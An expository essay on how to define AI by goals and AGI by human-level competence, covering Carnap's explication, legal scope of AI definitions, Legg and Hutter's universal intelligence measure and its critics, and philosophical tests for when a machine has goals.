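# Defining AI by Goals and AGI by Human-Level Competence, and What the Definitions Do in Policy

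## What a working definition does and how to judge one

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to both a research field that took shape in the 1950s and the systems it produces, such as programs that play chess, diagnose eye diseases, write prose or steer cars. Neither researchers nor the legislators who now regulate these systems have ever settled on a definition, but two short ones recur in much of the writing on the subject. One describes AI as a system that acts toward goals. The other describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several companies have set out to build, as an AI about as competent as people across most domains.

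Both are working definitions, which a writer adopts for a stated purpose. Readers should judge them by how well they serve that purpose, and it makes little sense to ask whether they are true. Readers can ask what each definition covers and leaves out, and whether two people who apply it to the same machine would get the same answer.

### Reporting a meaning and choosing one

What makes a definition good depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives three examples: a commission defining a border aims at precision, a court defining "person" aims at fairness, and a lexicographer aims at accuracy. A descriptive definition reports how people already use a word, so a mismatch with usage counts against it. If someone defined "bird" as an animal that flies, a penguin would refute the definition. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning. The encyclopedia's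 example is "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that raimexes are really something else, because the definition isn't meant to match an earlier use.

A descriptive definition of AI is easy to give but has little use. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, holds that the dictionary meaning of the term is fairly clear, namely whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal reviewer can use that to decide whether a submission falls within the journal's scope, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to build or a legislator decide what to regulate. Pure stipulation has the opposite problem, because it can provide a clear rule that ignores how people use the word. If a parliament stipulated that "AI" means any machine containing more than a kilogram of silicon, everyone else would still understand the term in its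 ordinary sense.

Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher of science, described a middle course called explication. It replaces a vague concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum) for some purpose, keeping the central uses of the old word and stipulating the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the word "planet" as an easy case. Astronomers had found several bodies that resembled the nine recognised planets but had no binding rule for classifying them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight of the nine kept their status. Astronomers accepted the loss of Pluto for the sake of a clearer definition, not because an observation had shown that it was never a planet.

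*Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) divides the work into two stages. The person defining the term first clarifies the old concept informally, by separating its senses and listing cases where it plainly applies and cases where it plainly does not, and then states rules for the new one. Carnap's own study of probability shows why the informal stage matters. Rival theorists were criticising one another's definitions of "probability" while using the word for different things (Chen, 2026, *On the universal definition of intelligence*). Some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a statement, and others meant how often an event occurs in the long run. Disputes over AGI can arise in the same way. If one person means a machine that could do most paid jobs, and another means a machine that learns new skills as readily as a person does, they could disagree about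 whether AGI has arrived while agreeing on every fact about the machines.

### Carnap's four tests

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) Carnap proposed four tests for an explicatum: similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. All four are matters of degree.

Similarity means that people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Carnap allowed "considerable differences" between the two. His example was the everyday word "fish", which once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", that excludes them. But a new concept can differ too much from the old one. Chen observes that defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres would be exact but would have nothing to do with intelligence. Wang sets more specific limits for intelligence. A definition that does not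 apply to an ordinary human being is no longer about intelligence, and one that depends on specifically human traits rules out machine intelligence in advance. The concept also should not be so broad that it includes a program for sorting lists.

Exactness concerns the rules for using the term. Carnap's favourite illustration was the move from "warm" to "warmer than" to a temperature in degrees. Replacing one vague word with another does not make a definition more exact, yet much writing on intelligence does this. The Cambridge Dictionary defines intelligence partly as the ability to "understand and learn well". Chen objects that "understand" is no clearer than "intelligence", and that "learn well" may mean different things for a person and a machine.

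Carnap called a concept fruitful if it figures in many general laws. Zoologists can make many more generalizations about cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates than about everything that swims, so the first concept is more fruitful. Wang adapts the test to engineering, where a fruitful definition of AI gives a project a clear aim and guides its design decisions. The nearest equivalent in policy is whether the rule attached to the definition achieves what its drafters intended. Carnap ranked simplicity last, to be pursued only as far as the other three tests permit.

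The tests can conflict. *Working Definition*, a page from an online book on the theory of intelligence, notes that a simpler and more exact definition is often less close to the word's ordinary meaning. Wang compares the final choice to a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights subjectively. Two careful people can therefore apply all four tests and still prefer different definitions of AI, and Carnap's method provides no way to show that either is mistaken.

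The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not solve a philosophical problem but changes the subject. Carnap replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* reports, that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once they are stated precisely. The reply suits some questions better than others. Suppose a contract defined AGI as software that earns its owner a certain sum. The parties could use that definition to work out what they owe each other, but meeting it would not show whether machines can now think as broadly as people. Strawson's objection is fair when someone adopts a definition for one purpose and then presents the result as an answer to a different question.

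### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Lawyers judge a definition against the objective of the rule that contains it. The definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the objective gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that the objective does give reason to regulate. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues from European and American law and good legislative practice that a legal definition should avoid both faults. It should also be precise, understandable to non-experts, practicable (a court can apply it with little effort, using information it would normally have) and flexible enough to survive technical change. Precision is close to Carnap's exactness, but practicability has no real counterpart in his list. Practicability rules out some definitions that philosophers find interesting, because a court could not run a long experimental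 test of a machine's mind every time a case depended on the word "AI".

Definitions built on goals can cover both too much and too little. Schuett points out that game-playing programs achieve goals but plainly need no regulation. A definition that requires a system to *achieve* its goals also leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though that failure is what makes the car dangerous. The wording "acts toward goals" includes the car, since it acts toward its destination however badly it drives, but still includes the game-playing programs.

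Drafters have run into both faults. New York City created a task force in 2017 to examine its use of "automated decision systems". *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) reports that a city agency argued the proposed definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal to deciding which systems deserved oversight at all. The 2019 definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, had the opposite fault. It listed "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" as the outputs of AI, which arguably left out programs that generate pictures and text.

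Limiting a definition to sophisticated systems also carries a risk, because simpler systems can cause the same problems. When the United Kingdom cancelled school exams in 2020, regulators calculated grades with an algorithm that relied on decades-old statistical methods, so a law limited to modern machine learning would not have covered it. The algorithm showed the same problems of bias that people associate with complex AI, and senior civil servants resigned over it.

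Whether a definition is too broad or too narrow depends on what it is used for. The zoologist's concept of a fish works well in zoology but would work badly in a law against overhunting at sea, because it leaves out whales. Likewise, a law about machines that might escape human control should not cover spreadsheet formulas, but a law on fair treatment may need to cover a formula that decides who gets a school place.

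### Four ways to define AI

In the section *What Is AI?* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether the standard is human beings or an ideal of rationality.

| | Thinking | Behaving |
|---|---|---|
| **Human standard** | The system works through problems as a human mind does | The system does what people do, or does it as well as they do |
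| **Ideal standard** | The system draws correct inferences | The system acts so as to bring about the best outcome, given its objective |

Each cell has had its own research programme. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked in the human-thinking cell, comparing the order and timing of their General Problem Solver's reasoning steps with those of people solving the same problems. Alan Turing's 1950 test belongs to the human-behaviour cell. A computer passes if someone asking it written questions cannot tell whether a person is answering. The ideal-thinking cell descends from Aristotle's logic, and its weakness is that correct inference does not by itself produce action. Russell and Norvig favour the ideal-behaviour cell, where a "rational agent" acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. Inference is only one way to do this; a person who recoils from a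 hot stove acts well without inferring anything. Unlike imitation of human beings, this standard also has an exact mathematical form.

"Acts toward goals" belongs in the ideal-behaviour cell because it mentions neither human beings nor inner processes. It is weaker than Russell and Norvig's rational agent, because a system can act toward a goal without choosing the best action, or even a good one. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) found that AI researchers tend to favour ideal standards, while policy documents tend to use human ones.

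AGI, as writers usually define it, brings back the comparison with humans. That comparison can take two forms, which the table puts in one cell. Turing's test treats people as a model to imitate, so a machine that did long division instantly and without error would be recognizable as a machine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1990 definition, which the textbook's *Introduction* also places under acting humanly, covers machines that perform functions for which people need intelligence. It uses people as a standard of performance and doesn't restrict how the machine works. "About as competent as people" sets the same kind of standard. An AI could meet it while reasoning in ways that no human does, and while failing Turing's test because it answered too quickly.

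Neither definition is very exact. Schuett repeats the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's complaint that defining AI by goals replaces one hard word, "intelligence", with another, "goal". Defining AGI by comparison with people runs into the long dispute over what human intelligence is.

### Agents, models and harnesses

An agent, in the textbook's sense, is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from an earlier edition, illustrates this with a world of two squares, either of which may be dirty. The agent perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It sucks up any dirt it finds there and otherwise moves to the other square. That rule assigns an action to every possible history of perceptions, so it describes the agent's behaviour completely. An environment can also be digital.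 For example, a program that receives keystrokes and network traffic and responds by writing files is an agent.

This concept is so broad that it covers nearly everything. A pocket calculator perceives "2 + 2 =" and acts by displaying "4", but according to the chapter, calling it an agent would hardly help anyone understand it. The chapter uses "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world sharply into agents and non-agents. In *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) say that an agent acts intelligently only if its actions suit its goals and circumstances, it adapts when either changes, and it learns from experience.

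Today's best-known AI systems combine a model, which is the trained network by itself, with a harness, which is the software that gives the model memory, tools and a way to act. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word; repeating this step produces sentences. Typically, the harness passes the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model produces text that names a tool and what to do with it. The harness carries out the instruction, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. This lets a network that only turns text into text take actions such as booking a flight or deleting a database.

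Narrow AI handles one or a few kinds of task, while general AI handles many. Generality is separate from performance, which is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with some group of people. A chess program that can beat every human player is still narrow because it only plays chess.

### Seven test cases

The easiest way to judge a definition is to apply it to particular cases, and the awkward ones are the most useful. These seven cases range from a device that almost nobody calls intelligent to a being that everybody does.

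| Case | What it does | Why it is a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off | It seems to act toward a goal, yet few people would call it AI |
| Chess engine | Searches through possible moves and picks one | It outplays every human at a single task |
| Licence-plate reader | Turns camera images into plate numbers, which police can check against a list | It only reports; a police officer does the acting |
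| Robot vacuum | Steers itself around a home and cleans the floor | It acts in the physical world, by fairly simple rules |
| Bare next-word predictor | Continues a text, with no harness and no training beyond prediction | It has absorbed a vast range of material but pursues no evident task |
| Language model working as an agent | Uses tools through a harness to complete tasks that a user sets | It combines wide range with action |
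| Human adult | Perceives, plans, learns and acts across most of life | It is the yardstick for AGI, and no definition of intelligence should exclude it |

Specialists disagree about some of these cases. Lecture slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli, *Intelligent agents*, list thermostats as agents alongside robots and human beings. That makes thermostats agents in the broad sense, but not necessarily AI. Of the 98 AI researchers in a 2019 survey by Krafft and colleagues, 80 percent agreed at least somewhat that licence-plate readers are AI technology, but only 60 percent said the same of the Roomba, a robot vacuum. Of the two, only the Roomba moves about and acts for itself, so these researchers were evidently not classifying machines by agency alone.

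The two language-model cases are the most similar pair. The agent's network usually begins as a next-word predictor, which developers then train further and connect to a software harness. If a definition counts the agent as AI but not the predictor, the difference must lie in the extra training or the harness.

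## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

AI researchers were describing their subject in terms of goals long before legislators took an interest in it. In a 1988 passage that Wang quotes, John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, described AI as the study of methods for achieving goals when the available information is complex. He thought these methods would be similar whether a human, a Martian or a computer program was solving the problem. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help people achieve goals, such as strength and money. McCarthy thought that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether a machine is intelligent. He also admitted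 that nobody yet had a solid definition that didn't refer to human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent.

Russell and Norvig avoid that difficulty by judging a system on what it does. They call an agent rational if it picks the action with the best expected outcome, but this measures it against only one objective in one setting. A chess engine that always found the best move would be perfectly rational at chess, and the definition gives no way to compare it with a system that does a hundred things fairly well.

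In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to make that comparison. They began with ten definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists. Nearly all of the definitions describe an individual dealing with its surroundings and succeeding at something, and many stress learning, which would be unnecessary if the individual knew its surroundings completely. Legg and Hutter condensed this into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed each part of the phrase mathematically. They wanted an absolute number because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people, and a ranking relative to other machines would shift every time the machines improved.

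### Turning a task into an environment

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1 indicating how good the agent's situation is, and the agent replies with an action. The agent (π) is a rule that uses the history so far to assign a probability to each possible next action. The environment (μ) is a rule that uses the same history to assign a probability to each possible next observation and reward. The agent could be a computer program or a person pressing buttons.

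The reward lets the agent find out what its goal is. An agent with a built-in goal could have only that one. If testers explained the goal in words, they could test only agents that understand language, which would rule out dogs and cats. People who study animal intelligence solve this problem by using food as a reward, and Legg and Hutter copy them. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but one environment may reward winning a game and another solving a puzzle. Whoever specifies the environment therefore also specifies the goal, so Legg and Hutter never have to consider how an observer could tell whether a thermostat or a language model has a goal of its own.

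Their Two Coins Game shows how this works. In each cycle someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A player who guesses correctly keeps both coins. The possible actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, the observation is the number of heads, and the reward is 1 (for one dollar) or 0. If the coins are fair, the environment produces no heads a quarter of the time, one head half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess 1. If the coins are biased so that each lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, the best guess is 2, and an agent that kept count would eventually switch to it.

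### The value of an agent in one environment

The value V(π,μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, averaged over all the ways their interaction could go. Calculating this total requires deciding how many cycles to count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000.

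Researchers usually handle this by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a number slightly below 1 for each cycle of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want a definition that changed with the choice of this factor, and they pointed out that for every planning horizon, some task needs a longer one. They instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. V then always lies between 0 and 1, and the balance between early and late rewards depends on the environment.

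The coin game breaks this rule because the dollars can add up forever. Paying 1/2 for a correct first guess, 1/4 for a correct second guess, 1/8 for the third and so on fixes this by making a perfect run worth 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head then has a V of 0.5. An agent that guesses at random gets about 0.33, and one that always guesses two heads gets 0.25. No agent can expect more than 0.5, because nobody can predict a fair toss. V therefore measures how much an agent achieves, not how close it comes to the best possible performance.

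### Weighting environments by complexity

Legg and Hutter interpret a "wide range" of environments as every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards stay within the limit. There are infinitely many of these, so an average cannot give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones.

Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, which suggests that preferring simple explanations is part of what people mean by intelligence. An agent with that preference will tend to do well if simple environments carry the most weight.

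They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of random digits has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string can print it. Environments can be numbered in a list, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number of environment μ.

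Each environment gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every additional bit of complexity halves its weight. An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the weighted sum of its values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π,μ), summed over all the computable environments μ

A toy example with two environments shows how strongly the weights matter. One has a complexity of 3 bits and the other 10 bits. A specialist fails completely in the simple environment and performs perfectly in the complex one, while a generalist scores 0.3 in both.

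| | Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple environment | 3 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Complex environment | 10 | 1/1024 ≈ 0.001 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **≈ 0.001** | **≈ 0.038** |

The generalist's total is almost 39 times the specialist's, although the generalist does much worse in the complex environment. Even an agent that scored 0.01 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one would have a higher total than the specialist.

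A complex environment can be easy, since it might have an elaborate structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. A good agent can also fail in some environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins each of the first twelve notes but gets the player shot on the thirteenth. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. A contributor to the online discussion *Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range* mentions a more extreme case, a being that penalises all smart agents. The sum includes environments like these, but an extra rule for punishing good reasoning usually makes a program longer, so they would normally have little weight.

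### Why Deep Blue ranks below a table

Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank several agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very high V in the chess environment. But chess gets little weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue scores low everywhere else because it only plays chess. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it.

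They compare Deep Blue with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. When an observation is familiar, the program takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in many environments, so they conclude that it has a higher Υ than Deep Blue. They argue for this ranking without calculating either score.

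More capable learners rank higher still. A version of the program that remembers two cycles can learn to alternate between two actions, which the basic version cannot. Another version looks two steps ahead and can learn to use a playground slide, where climbing earns no reward, but sliding down earns sixteen times as much as resting at the bottom. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier and that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

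It is unclear where a human would rank. Much of the brain specialises in handling signals from the human senses, so Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. A low human score would be awkward, since people are the standard example of intelligence.

The toy case also shows that a broader agent does not always score higher under the formula. An agent that scores 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one gets 0.125, while an agent that scores 0.9 in both gets only about 0.113. Legg and Hutter note that the shortest programs contribute by far the most to the full sum. Υ therefore depends mainly on competence in simple environments, and wide abilities raise an agent's score only as much as the weights allow.

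### What the definition leaves out

Legg and Hutter deliberately left consciousness, resemblance to people and an agent's inner workings out of the formula, and they call their approach "unabashedly functional". Two well-known thought experiments by philosophers challenge any such definition. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses like a person by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. John Searle imagined someone who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules for handling the symbols.

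Legg and Hutter reply that a lookup table with a very high Υ could, by definition, solve an enormous range of problems, and they don't care how it does so. If understanding improves an agent's performance in some environment, Υ already reflects the improvement. If it makes no difference to performance anywhere, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They say the same about consciousness and emotion, without denying that either exists. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to predict what a machine can do, but it doesn't help determine whether a machine can suffer.

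The definition also sets no minimum score for intelligence. Some environments give reward whatever the agent does, so every agent, even a thermostat, scores above zero. This fits McCarthy's view that intelligence is a matter of degree, but a legislator who wanted to use Υ to decide which systems count as AI would have to choose a minimum score, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one.

### Nobody can compute the score

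Finding K would require showing that no shorter program does the same job. That would mean checking all the shorter programs, and there is no general method for telling which of them will run forever. K is therefore uncomputable, and so is Υ.

Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is different from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could have constructed a patterned sequence that passed them all. A definition of intelligence as success on a fixed list of tasks would have the same weakness, because an engineer could build a machine that did well on the list and was useless at everything else.

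They suggest estimating Υ by generating environments at random, running the agent in each and weighting the results. A tester could replace K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. The researcher José Hernández-Orallo had already done this in the C-Test, in which people complete letter sequences of known complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and harder ones reach 14. People's results looked reasonable, but they only make predictions in the test and never act on anything. Legg and Veness (2011) returned to the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test "is not straightforward".

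The comparison with randomness is a fair defence of Υ as a theoretical ideal, but it doesn't make the definition usable in law, because two regulators who drew different samples of environments could get different scores for the same machine.

### The choice of reference machine

A program that is short on one computer may be long on another, so K depends on the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translator program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to K. But K appears in the exponent of the weights, where a few extra bits make a large difference. Suppose a second machine swaps the complexities in the toy case, so the environment where the specialist excels takes 3 bits and the other takes 10. The specialist now scores 0.125 and the generalist still scores 0.038, which reverses their ranking.

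Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple, and they found that their ranking of basic agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that unnatural choices can severely distort the scores. For any chosen agent, even AIXI, there is an environment that never gives any reward if an agent starts with the chosen agent's first action, and gives full reward forever if it starts with any other. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it gets 99 percent of the weight, so the chosen agent scores at most 0.01 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. A related construction gives a reference machine on which an agent that does nothing scores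 arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

One answer is that nobody would choose such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but report that no one has managed to say which machines are natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single some out by how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but found that the mathematical problem has no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translator to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

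Any ranking of agents over all computable environments depends on how much each environment counts, even if the ranking gives the agents no scores. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people can sometimes compare things they can't measure. One could call an agent more intelligent than another, without weighting the environments, if it did at least as well in all of them and better in some. But Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent ever meets this condition. If two agents ever act differently, there is an environment that rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another that does the opposite.

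Some critics reject the preference for simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance across many environments, but not the use of Occam's razor to weight them. At least for practical purposes, simplicity is a poor guide to importance. Driving a car and diagnosing an illness matter a great deal to people, but a short program probably couldn't describe either task.

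### Goals that reward may not capture

Using reward to stand in for goals has drawbacks that Legg and Hutter partly acknowledge. An agent that learns its task from rewards has to work out both what the task is and how to do it. Legg and Hutter note that experiments on animals mix up these two abilities, which makes the results hard to interpret. The same problem would arise in testing a machine that can follow instructions well but has to learn its task from rewards instead.

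They also concede that rewards don't come from the universe itself. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, as pain is when someone touches a hot stove, and in people that interpretation happens inside the individual. They could not place this interpretation inside the agent, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the world and issues the rewards, but for simplicity they made this system part of the environment.

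Another problem is that V is an expected total, so it allows any goal to be traded against any other. Someone might refuse to accept even the slightest risk of breaking a promise, whatever the benefit. But if breaking the promise lowers the total reward by a finite amount and the benefit raises it, a small enough risk is always worth taking, so no assignment of rewards can represent this person's attitude exactly. A defender could reply that hardly anyone behaves this way, since people who make promises still cross roads and risk an accident that would stop them from keeping their word. That is probably true of most human goals, but some rules that people would like machines to follow are absolute in this sense.

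### Limits on time and memory

Several older definitions say that an intelligent system must work with limited resources. Legg and Hutter consider this condition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, a definition need not mention them, and if a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and reason as well as a person, they would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

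The claim that the condition is superfluous is weaker than it looks. In their model the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits as long as the agent needs. A machine that took a century over each move would get the same Υ as one that made the same moves in a second each, even though only the fast one could drive a car. The score rewards agents for learning from few observations but ignores how much computation they need. McCarthy cared about the amount of computation. He thought chess programs used huge amounts of it to make up for their lack of understanding, and that this showed their designers did not understand the mechanisms involved.

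The AI researcher Pei Wang offers a rival definition of intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must have finite processing power and memory, work in real time, and be open to tasks that nobody prepared it for. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value as time passes. The system adapts by using past experience to deal with new situations as well as these limits allow. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* includes goals in the definition, describing intelligence as the ability of a system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources".

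Wang objects that AIXI in effect considers every possibility and picks the best, which most people would not call an intelligent way to solve a problem. He adds that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit. He also argues that in Legg and Hutter's model, an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This criticism seems mistaken, because the environment responds to the whole history of the agent's actions. Those actions can change the environment's state, though not the rules that govern it.

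Deep Blue has a low Υ because it can do only one thing, and it does badly on Wang's definition because it follows a fixed procedure. The two definitions disagree sharply about a gigantic lookup table, which could have a very high Υ. Wang would not call it intelligent at all, since for him the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality falls somewhere between the two definitions. It requires the most successful behaviour a system can produce with its available information and computing power. The AI researcher François Chollet later based a definition on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

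The problem with Wang's definition is that it gives little credit for success. A system counts as adapting if it adjusts sensibly based on its experience, even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), who like much of the definition, suggest that success at tasks should count slightly more. Otherwise, a robot that keeps changing its gait for good reasons but still falls over could count as intelligent, while a reliable robot with a fixed gait would not.

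## When a system counts as having a goal

Defining intelligence by goals helps only if people can tell which systems have them. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, doubted that regulators could. In ordinary speech a goal is an intention, and Scherer thought that whether a machine can intend anything is more a metaphysical question than a legal or scientific one. Leaving intention out makes the definition far too broad. If a goal is any end that someone can state specifically, then a simple stamping machine has the goal of stamping. Scherer instead defined AI as machines that can do tasks that would require intelligence if a person did them, and admitted that this definition was circular.

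Regulators can't supply the goal themselves, as Legg and Hutter's testers do, because they have to classify machines that other people have built.

The worry about metaphysics is the weaker half of the objection. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that contract, tort, corporate and criminal law have never treated intent as a simple report on someone's inner states. Courts routinely infer intent, impute it and even treat it as a fiction, because they need it to allocate blame and manage risk. Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it without making the system a legal person. A law can therefore mention a machine's goals without settling whether the machine has a mind. But excluding the stamping machine still requires some test for having a goal.

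### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's materials and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the system will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour, whatever else is true of it.

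A chess engine easily counts as having a goal. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. An opponent who assumes that the engine has the goal of winning can predict that it will play one of those few, and has no practical way to predict this from the machine's circuits.

Dennett raised the objection that this is too easy. Someone could say that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and the lectern does stay put. The lectern still doesn't qualify, because attributing these beliefs and desires to it doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. Everyone already knew it would stay put and invented the desire to match. The same reply works for the stamping machine, since anyone who knows that it stamps learns nothing more from hearing that it wants to.

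The thermostat is harder to exclude. A person who knows nothing about wiring can predict when the boiler will start by supposing that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, although an engineer can predict it without supposing this. Dennett did not want the answer to depend on what the observer knows. He wrote that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact. He therefore counted the thermostat, though he called it about the most minimal case worth considering. It has no concept of heat, and the same device with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it a camera to detect shivering people and enabled it to choose where to buy fuel, it would fit fewer other jobs, and it would make more sense to say that its goal concerned the warmth of this room.

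John McCarthy was happy to call a thermostat intentional. In his notes, *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he compares this to including 1 or 2 in the number system. He grants that the case is trivial, but argues that a theory that left out the simplest cases just to impress sceptics would be worse.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposed a "unity condition", under which it is legitimate to attribute a goal to a system only if the goal groups together behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A rule linking that stimulus to that movement covers everything it does, so there is no reason to add that it wants food. An animal that stalks, digs and steals in response to quite different sights and smells would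 meet the condition, because the only thing these episodes share is that each tends to get it food.

A thermostat fails this condition, since a rule linking temperature to a switch covers all its behaviour. A chess engine meets it because moves as different as giving up a pawn in one position and retreating its queen in another all improve its chances of winning. For a definition of AI, Bennett's condition works better than Dennett's, because it excludes both simple machines without any inquiry into minds. Its drawback is that someone must judge how varied the behaviour has to be. Bennett accepted that this is a matter of degree, though he thought some things do not meet the condition to any degree.

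### Changing what an action does

Behaviour can also fit a goal by accident. A rock stuck in a pipe can reduce the flow of water as well as a valve does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. The rock does not, because it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

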